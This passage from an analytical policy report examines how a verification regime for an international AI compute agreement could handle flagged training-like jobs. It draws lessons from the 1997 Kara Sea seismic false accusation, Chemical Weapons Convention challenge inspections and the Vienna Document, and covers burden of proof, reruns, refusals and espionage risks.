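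The remedy is to calibrate the classifier on the inspected state's own hardware before anyone makes an accusation, and to start exchanging data without waiting for ratification. Daley points out that an international group of seismologists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Joint technical work can therefore come before a political agreement, though work on AI would have to move much faster.

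### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On August 16, 1997, seismographs recorded a small tremor near Russia's Arctic test site on the island of Novaya Zemlya. The year before, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. About an hour after the tremor, computers at an international data center in Virginia placed it under the Kara Sea. Richards and Kim (1997) report that the center's experts reached almost the same location a few days later.

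On August 18 a committee led by the CIA nevertheless told senior officials that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test. According to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), satellite photographs had shown workers at the test site lowering equipment into the ground, and one analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for earlier tests. The tremor had also come close to 5 a.m., and past Russian tests had been similarly punctual. The committee discarded the readings from stations in Russia and Sweden because it thought their sensors were poorly calibrated. It concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. Its alert to officials left out this doubt and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian test.

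The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and an American diplomat protested in Moscow. In late August the U.S. government said publicly that an event "with explosive characteristics" had occurred near the test site. Russia denied testing and demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL.

The evidence for an earthquake was strong. Ringdal et al. (1997), working in Norway, placed the tremor at least 100 kilometers from the test site. Richards and Kim noted that the water there was about 400 meters deep, that an aftershock followed about four hours later, and that the balance between two types of seismic wave was typical of an earthquake. The treaty network's nearest station was out of service. But a Finnish station outside the network had recorded both this tremor and an earlier Russian test, so seismologists could compare them.

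Correcting the accusation took much longer than making it. Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on August 21 that the event was offshore, and the CIA's committee accepted this in early September. In mid-October a National Security Council official was still calling it "more likely than not explosive". On November 4 the CIA (1997) published an outside panel's conclusion that the tremor was "almost certainly" not nuclear. The panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

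The analysts had reason to be suspicious. The panel agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments on the island that month, which Russia said involved no nuclear fission. The activity made it more likely that a tremor at the test site would be a nuclear test, but it was not evidence about a tremor 100 kilometers away. The same mistake is possible with data centers. A flag and a satellite picture of suspicious construction strengthen each other only if the flagged chips are in that building.

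The immediate harm was a diplomatic quarrel of about eleven weeks. The treaty's reputation may have suffered more, because President Clinton sent it to the Senate on September 23, in the middle of the dispute. Richards and Kim complained that some people were using the event to question whether anyone could verify the treaty. They thought it showed that verification was possible, since the network had easily located a tremor so weak that a similar network could probably detect an ordinary nuclear explosion of 0.05 kilotons. The CIA's panel concluded that very small tests are hard to identify. Both conclusions can be true, because a tiny experiment might produce no measurable tremor.

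Outsiders corrected the American government because they had their own data. Richards and Kim count more than 10,000 seismographic stations worldwide, most of which have nothing to do with treaties. Measurements from inside a data center would probably be available only to the operator and the verifier, so an innocent state might have no independent data to support its denial. The verifier would then need its own safeguards against a garbled alert. It could require a second team to examine the raw measurements before any protest, and send ministers the team's doubts along with its conclusion.

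### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002) reported that no member had used its right to request a challenge inspection in the first five years, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba had accused the United States. Some officials already feared that the right would lose all credibility if no member used it soon. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) still called such a request "uncharted territory", and there is no public record of one since.

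On April 7, 2018, a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. They could have demanded an inspection of any of the three under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, had already visited one of the sites, the Barzah research center, twice under a separate decision and found no banned chemicals or forbidden activity.

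One explanation for the reluctance is that an inspection might find nothing. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find anything as clear as filled munitions and expected at best a pattern of anomalies. A badly run first inspection that failed to settle the matter could damage the whole convention. Barzah shows why an accuser might worry, since Syria had more than five weeks' notice before the first visit and the inspectors did not see every area. Chlorine also has many lawful uses, so finding it would have proved little without evidence of what it was for. Another clean result would have strengthened Syria's denial without showing that it was true.

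Fear of retaliation is a plausible explanation too. Tucker lists the risk of a counter-inspection and the need to protect intelligence sources among the considerations that would influence a request. A country with many secret military and industrial sites has more to lose from an exchange of inspections, and both the United States and China would be in that position under a compute agreement. Protecting sources should matter less for AI, because if the evidence comes from sensors that both sides have agreed to install, the accuser does not have to reveal a spy or a satellite's capabilities.

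Leklem and Maheshwari put more weight on powerful patrons that protect the accused. Russia and Iran supported the Syrian government throughout the civil war. But a patron cannot easily block an inspection under the convention, because stopping one takes a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 votes, within 12 hours. The United States and its allies were also willing to bomb Syria despite its alliance with Russia, so fear of offending Russia is unlikely to have been their main reason for not requesting an inspection. Protection may matter more for other accusers, or after an inspection, when states have to agree on a response.

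The likelihood of an inconclusive result therefore seems the best explanation for why accusers did not request an inspection in Syria. For Iran, fear of retaliation and the need to protect sources are at least as plausible, and the public record does not settle which explanation is right. Governments may also have a less respectable reason to avoid an inspection, which is that it might end an accusation they could otherwise repeat for years.

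Political protection could matter far more in a compute agreement than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where no single member can block an inspection of itself. If the council in the draft by Scher and colleagues needs both the American and the Chinese vote to approve a challenge inspection, either country can block an inspection of itself.

Reluctance to accuse also limits how much a good classifier can deter. In the inspection game described earlier, deterring an undisguised run required a 20 percent chance of exposure. If a classifier catches 90 percent of such runs but the verifier's government pursues only one case in ten, the chance of exposure is 9 percent. Catching every run would raise it only to 10 percent.

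States can prepare for the first challenge inspection by holding practice ones. By 2002 eight countries, including Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, had done so. The British exercises showed that inspectors could have some form of access to every building, however sensitive, if the hosts prepared carefully. They also showed that inspectors grew suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful. Practice inspections of data centers would involve no accusation, and would show in advance what inspectors can establish about a flagged job without seeing its data.

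### The harm in both directions

In these cases, both false accusations and reluctance to accuse have weakened verification. False accusations gave opponents of test bans a reason to distrust seismology even when the instruments were working well. Reluctance to accuse has left challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool, unused, so a violator has little reason to expect one.

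None of the false accusations in these cases led to an inspection, so the cases provide no evidence for or against the earlier calculations' assumption that a wrongful inspection does a third as much harm as a missed training run. Historians can study accusations that became public and turned out to be wrong, but they rarely learn about justified suspicions that governments kept to themselves. Reluctance to accuse has therefore probably done more harm than the record shows.

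Both false accusations came from errors in handling seismic data, so a more accurate sensor would not have prevented them. The seismographs recorded the Soviet tests properly and correctly placed the 1997 tremor at sea. In the Soviet case, a panel then adopted only half of a correction, and in the 1997 case, an alert omitted a committee's doubts. Requiring stronger evidence before any accusation would have helped in both cases, but it would also give a government that suspects a chemical weapons program another reason to wait.

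## Who has to explain a flagged job

If an agreement requires strong evidence before an accusation, the accuser has to do most of the work. An agreement could instead require the operator of a flagged job to show that the job was lawful. Existing treaties combine the two approaches. The accuser may have to justify its request for an inspection, the inspected state may have to explain the activity that looked suspicious, and someone has to pay if the suspicion proves wrong.

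### What existing treaties require

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, contains the rules for challenge inspections of chemical sites. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues borrows from these rules. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) has similar rules for suspected nuclear tests but is not in force. The Vienna Document covers troop movements among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia and the United States. Its procedures are only "politically binding", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023).

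| | Justifying the request | Explaining the activity | Paying if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Accuser supplies its information; three quarters of the council can stop the inspection | Accused state answers a question within 10 days | Accuser may bear costs if it abused its right |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | Accuser needs technical data and 30 of 51 votes | Accused state answers a question within 48 hours | Accuser may pay costs and lose rights if the request was frivolous or abusive |
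| Vienna Document | Asking state gives the cause of its concern | Other state answers within 48 hours | No penalty |
| Draft AI treaty | Accuser needs credible information and the consent of the United States and China | Accused state answers within 5 days | No penalty, but at most 20 inspections a year in one country |

The voting rules determine how much justification an accuser needs. Suppose a third of a council's members support an inspection, a third oppose it and a third abstain. Under the chemical convention, the inspection goes ahead, because its opponents are far short of the three quarters needed to block it and have only 12 hours to find more votes. Under the test-ban treaty, it fails, because it has fewer than the 30 votes it needs. Neither treaty lets the accuser or the accused vote, whereas the AI draft gives the only two votes to the two states most likely to accuse each other.

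Neither existing treaty specifies how probable a violation must be. The test-ban treaty requires data from its monitoring network or technical intelligence a state gathered lawfully. The chemical convention requires all appropriate information behind the concern. A compute agreement could be more exact, because engineers can measure a classifier's errors. It could require the accuser to submit the raw measurements, the version of the classifier, and the share of lawful jobs that this version flags on the accused state's hardware.

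Once an inspection begins, both treaties give the accused state the right and the obligation to make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* explains how a state can do this without giving up its secrets. Under a procedure called managed access, the state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or have the inspectors pick a random share of the buildings to inspect. Wherever it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way.

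Managed access suits a chemical plant because inspectors can still take a sample when every screen is off. In a data center, the evidence is in the computers, and the annex expressly allows an operator to cover the servers and log off, which would leave inspectors with only covered racks to look at. A compute agreement would need its own list of acceptable substitutes for direct access, such as rerunning the job in a sealed room, and the parties should settle that list before their first dispute.

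The evidence determines how much explanation it is fair to demand. In November 2022 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency told Iran to provide "technically credible explanations" for processed uranium particles at three undeclared locations and asked where the material was now, according to the IAEA (2023). Processed uranium at an undeclared site has few innocent explanations, so it was reasonable to expect Iran to supply one. A power trace that resembles training has many innocent explanations, and the same demand would fall mostly on lawful operators.

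Both treaties penalize abusive inspection requests but not mistaken ones. Under the test-ban treaty, a state that makes a frivolous request may have to pay for the inspection preparations, and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections or sit on the council. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the council must consider whether a state that abuses its right to request an inspection should pay some of the costs. A state that acted in good faith on a classifier's false alarm would owe nothing under either treaty. These provisions also don't compensate a company whose work the inspectors interrupted.

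The Vienna Document shows how a duty to answer can work without a penalty. According to Raynova's (2016) summary in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, a state may ask another about unusual military activity outside normal peacetime locations, and the other must reply within 48 hours. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the first state can call a meeting within another 48 hours. Under the 1999 text (OSCE, 2005), every participating state receives both the question and the answer. The host state may also invite worried states to visit, and it covers their costs inside the country.

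On February 11, 2022, Ukraine used this procedure to ask Russia about its forces near the border, and Russia missed the deadline, according to the reference page *Vienna Document*. Russia invaded 11 days after the deadline. Belarus answered a question about an exercise by saying only that it was below the reporting threshold, a reply Estonian officials called "insufficient". A state could likewise answer every question about a flagged cluster by saying only that the run was below the compute limit. The chemical convention guards against such replies by requiring the state to explain how its answer resolves the doubt.

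### Declared data centers and suspected sites

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the operator of a declared site bears nearly the whole burden of explaining, while for a suspected site the burden falls on the accuser. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, must be in a declared facility that the coalition's technical body monitors continuously. The body can require the operator to declare its jobs and rerun some of them. If it still isn't satisfied, the chips must be off. For a suspected site, the accuser must first persuade both the United States and China.

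A workload classifier can only flag chips that already have sensors. Inspectors would already have access to an ordinary declared data center, so a flag there would rarely require a challenge inspection. For military and intelligence facilities, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The verifier would therefore rely most on classifiers at these facilities, where flags would be hardest to check in person.

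The cap of 20 inspections a year also means that more flagged jobs have to be resolved by explanation instead of inspection. In the earlier example, a fleet of 100,000 chips produced about 11 wrongful inspections a year even after two independent tests. A country with a million such chips would have about 114. Explanations would have to resolve more than four fifths of these cases to keep inspections within the cap, and that would leave no inspections for genuine violations.

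Scher and colleagues give the accused state five days to answer a question about a flagged job, half the ten days allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they accept that five may still be too long. The state has 36 hours to acknowledge the question. At the paper's processing rate, 10,000 H100s reach the upper compute limit in 28 hours, so a state that started cheating when the question arrived could finish four forbidden runs before its answer was due.

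Questioning the operator can therefore establish what happened, but usually too late to stop it. The agreement could let the technical body pause a flagged job until the operator answers, as the draft already allows for approved training runs that show worrying abilities. A pause would stop a cheater in time, but it would also penalize lawful operators before anyone had checked the flag. Pausing a lawful job on 2,000 chips for five days would waste 240,000 chip-hours, nearly as many as a run at the upper limit requires.

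### Explaining before anyone asks

An operator can also explain a job before it raises suspicion. This is more credible than explaining it after the verifier asks, because the operator doesn't yet know which jobs the verifier will ask about and can't fit the story to the evidence.

The test-ban treaty uses this idea for large chemical explosions, such as mining blasts, which shake the ground much as a small nuclear test does. Its protocol invites states to voluntarily report any single explosion of 300 tonnes of TNT or more. A legal text published by the Government of Canada would require whoever carries out the blast to report it, but the provision is not in force. Reported blasts also help seismologists calibrate their stations, because they know what caused the signal. A declared simulation could likewise help calibrate a classifier by providing a labeled recording of lawful work on real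 hardware.

Plants that make medical isotopes are an even closer parallel to lawful jobs that look like training. Many hospital scans rely on an isotope that producers obtain by irradiating uranium, and processing the uranium releases radioactive xenon. Underground nuclear tests can leak radioactive xenon too. The treaty's monitoring network samples the air for it because seismographs alone can't show whether an explosion was nuclear. A lawful plant can therefore set off the same detectors as a nuclear test.

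Some producers have responded by measuring the xenon in their exhaust stacks and sharing the readings. Analysts can combine these with weather data to calculate how much of the plant's xenon should have reached a given station. If the plant accounts for all the xenon the station detected, no further explanation is needed. The producer reveals some information about its output but avoids repeated questions, and the network can detect a real test more easily.

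The Vienna Document requires notice of lawful activity that might alarm a neighbor. States must announce an exercise at least 42 days ahead if it involves, for example, 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks. If the troops themselves get no advance notice, the state gives notice when the exercise starts. Miotto argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states should draw on the document for similar measures covering military AI.

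A compute agreement could require notice of any simulation that uses, say, 1,000 chips for more than a day, along with a sample recording of its power draw. A weather service that has just spotted a hurricane couldn't give forty-two days' notice, but the rule for surprise exercises would work well. The draft by Scher and colleagues already requires far more for permitted training. Before a run above 10²² operations, the operator must report all the training code and data and estimate the total number of operations. Inspectors from the United States and China, both on site, must then approve the run in writing.

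Notice alone proves little, because an evader could announce a simulation and train a model instead. The isotope producers' information is useful because they measure what leaves the stack. For a compute job, notice narrows the question from what the chips were doing to whether the announced job really ran, which can be checked by rerunning the job.

### One simulation, from question to inspection

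Suppose an aircraft maker simulates the airflow around a new wing on 2,000 H100s for a week. The program saves its state every hour. A classifier flags almost every window, and the verifier combines the flags into one case. The job used 336,000 chip-hours, so if it had been training, it could have reached 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the upper limit in the draft. The numbers are invented, but the last two steps follow the draft's deadlines:

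| Step | What the verifier requests | What it learns about the job | What else comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check notices | Nothing new | Whether anyone announced a simulation for that week | Nothing |
| 2. Ask the operator | A short description | The program and its purpose | The company is designing a wing, and the operator learns that the job scored above the threshold |
| 3. Read the records | The job log and the times and sizes of saved files | Whether the chips, times and energy use fit a simulation | How large the company's simulations are and how often it runs them |
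| 4. Rerun a part | Three randomly chosen hours of the job | Whether the saved results are genuine | Ideally nothing |
| 5. Ask the government | An official explanation within five days | The state's own account | The council learns that one state suspects another |
| 6. Inspect the site | Entry within 24 hours | Which chips, cables and storage are there | The building's layout, its security and other customers' equipment |

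The first four steps involve no accusation by a government, and each can end the case. They also take less evidence to justify than an inspection, as the earlier calculation of staged thresholds showed.

Step 4 is the most informative. The verifier picks three of the 168 hours, and the operator reruns each from one saved state to the next. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would have occupied 140 of the 168 hours, so the verifier has a more than 99 percent chance of picking at least one falsely reported hour. The three reruns take 6,000 chip-hours in total, or 1.8 percent of the original job.

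The same three hours provide almost no evidence about a small violation. These chips reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about 84 minutes, which could fit into two of the hourly intervals. The verifier would then have about a 4 percent chance of picking one of them. A successful rerun can therefore rule out a large forbidden run but not a small unreported one.

As with other replayed jobs, the operator must have given the verifier hashes of the saved states when the job ran. Otherwise, it could use its 2,800 spare chips to run the simulation after the question arrived and finish within the five days the draft allows for an answer.

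A rerun also gives the verifier a new power recording of a job whose contents are now known. If the classifier flags the job again, engineers have a reproducible false alarm they can use to recalibrate the classifier before the company's next simulation.

Now suppose the same program simulates a missile. The state won't describe the shape, and even the size of the saved files might reveal how detailed the simulation is. The state could offer to run the program on a harmless shape with the verifier's sensors attached. That would show that such simulations set off the classifier, but not that one was running during the week in question. A rerun in a sealed room, like the one Cankaya proposes, would show whether one was, if the state trusted the room.

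If it did not, the case would reach step 5 unresolved. An inspection a week later might add little, because the job would have finished and the same chips can run either kind of work. Inspectors could count the chips, look for hidden connections to other clusters and, if the state let them read the disks, search for stored model weights. A laboratory that refused to rerun its code in a sealed room probably wouldn't let inspectors read its disks either.

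The draft also lets officials watch the site during the 24 hours before entry and inspect any people or vehicles that leave. At a chemical plant, that might catch a truck full of precursors, but model weights can leave through a network cable or on a small drive. The equivalent measure for a data center would be to record outgoing network traffic as soon as the council approves the inspection.

### What a refusal proves

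Baker and colleagues suggest that when a state refuses to cooperate, an agreement could either presume a violation or treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation. How well a refusal supports the presumption depends on how often innocent operators refuse.

Suppose a violator refuses to explain a flagged job 80 percent of the time and otherwise tries to lie. If only 2 percent of lawful commercial operators refuse, a refusal is 40 times as likely from a violator as from a lawful operator. That is slightly stronger evidence than a flag on a single window from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. If 60 percent of lawful military laboratories refuse, the ratio is 1.3, so a refusal is almost no evidence of a violation, and presuming guilt would mostly punish states for having secrets.

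A refusal would be more informative if states had better ways to protect secrets. If a sealed room that both sides trusted reduced refusals by lawful military laboratories from 60 to 10 percent, the ratio would rise from 1.3 to 8. The chemical convention's duty to offer alternatives has a similar effect, because it helps distinguish a state that keeps a building closed but proposes another way to settle the matter from one that proposes nothing. Inspectors must also report how much cooperation they received.

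Finding a procedural violation does not depend on these percentages, but it would be fair only if every operator knew in advance which records to keep and which requests to accept. The response could also be milder than for secret training, such as more frequent checks at that site for a few months.

### State, cloud provider or customer

Treaties bind states, which use national law to make companies comply. Scher and colleagues cite a 1998 American act and Commerce Department regulations that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms. However, there may be no single party that knows enough to explain a flagged job. The cloud provider knows which chips the job used and for how long, but often only the customer knows the code and its purpose. The government may know none of this, yet it has to answer to the other states.

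A flagged job is harder to explain when the customer is abroad, because the state that hosts the chips must explain the job but can't summon the customer. The draft would not by itself stop people in countries outside the agreement from renting monitored chips remotely. Providers could require customers, by contract, to keep certain records and answer questions within two days. The provider would then handle the first steps in the table, and the government would get involved only if the customer failed to answer.

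Even a few questions could be a serious burden for a small laboratory. A university group with 64 H100s might run 200 short experiments a month, while a cloud provider with 50,000 chips might run 10,000 jobs. If 0.5 percent of jobs produce a persistent false alarm, as in the earlier fleet example, the group gets one question a month and the provider gets 50. Per chip, the group gets about 16 times as many. If each answer takes 20 hours, the group spends an eighth of a full-time researcher's time on answers. The provider needs about six full-time employees, but it can spread their cost over thousands of customers.

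Which clusters are monitored matters more to such a group than the classifier's threshold. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so the group would fall outside it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cover the group, because the group's 64 chips are four times the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters. The group might have to move its chips to a larger data center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be very burdensome, since many researchers already rent computing this way.

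The verifier could also avoid most of these questions by checking how long a job ran. At the draft's rate, 64 H100s need about 44 hours to reach 10²² operations. A single experiment that runs for less time on those chips can't break the lower limit, so the verifier could clear it automatically. The verifier would still have to add up related experiments in case someone had split a larger run.

For questions that remain, the verifier's budget could pay operators a fixed sum whenever a flagged job turns out to be lawful. At an assumed $5,000 each, the 100 false cases a month in the fleet example would cost $6 million a year. This would give the verifier a reason to reduce false alarms without penalizing states for honest mistakes. Such penalties could make governments even more reluctant to raise a suspicion. The payment should cover only the operator's costs; otherwise a data center could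 profit by running jobs that look like training.

### When questions become espionage

A weapons laboratory would reveal little by answering a question about one simulation, but a year of its job logs would show when its large simulations started and stopped. A rival might be able to infer from those logs that a new design was under way, even without seeing the code.

The chemical convention limits this risk by barring citizens of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. Inspectors may not keep material that proves irrelevant. Under the AI draft, both sides must approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. But another clause requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering. Each government would therefore receive any log that a laboratory in the other country gave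 to the technical body.

Scher and colleagues include that clause because they expect neither government to trust a verdict it can't check for itself. Their draft therefore gives up some secrecy to gain confidence. An agreement could give up less if both governments trusted the equipment that produced the verdict. Drawing on nuclear treaties, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that preparation could make the foreseeable problems of AI verification manageable. The preparations it calls for include a secure, affordable way to check hardware during an inspection without exposing private information.

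Until such equipment exists, the parties could limit the verifier's discretion by capping the number of questions per site and keeping a shared record of every question and the flag behind it. Suppose military sites produce 10 percent of the persistent flags in a country but receive 30 of the verifier's 50 questions in a month, when a neutral choice would give them about five. The inspected state could take those figures to the council as evidence of abuse. It would have trouble proving abuse from any single question, because with a low threshold the verifier nearly always has a real flag to justify the question.
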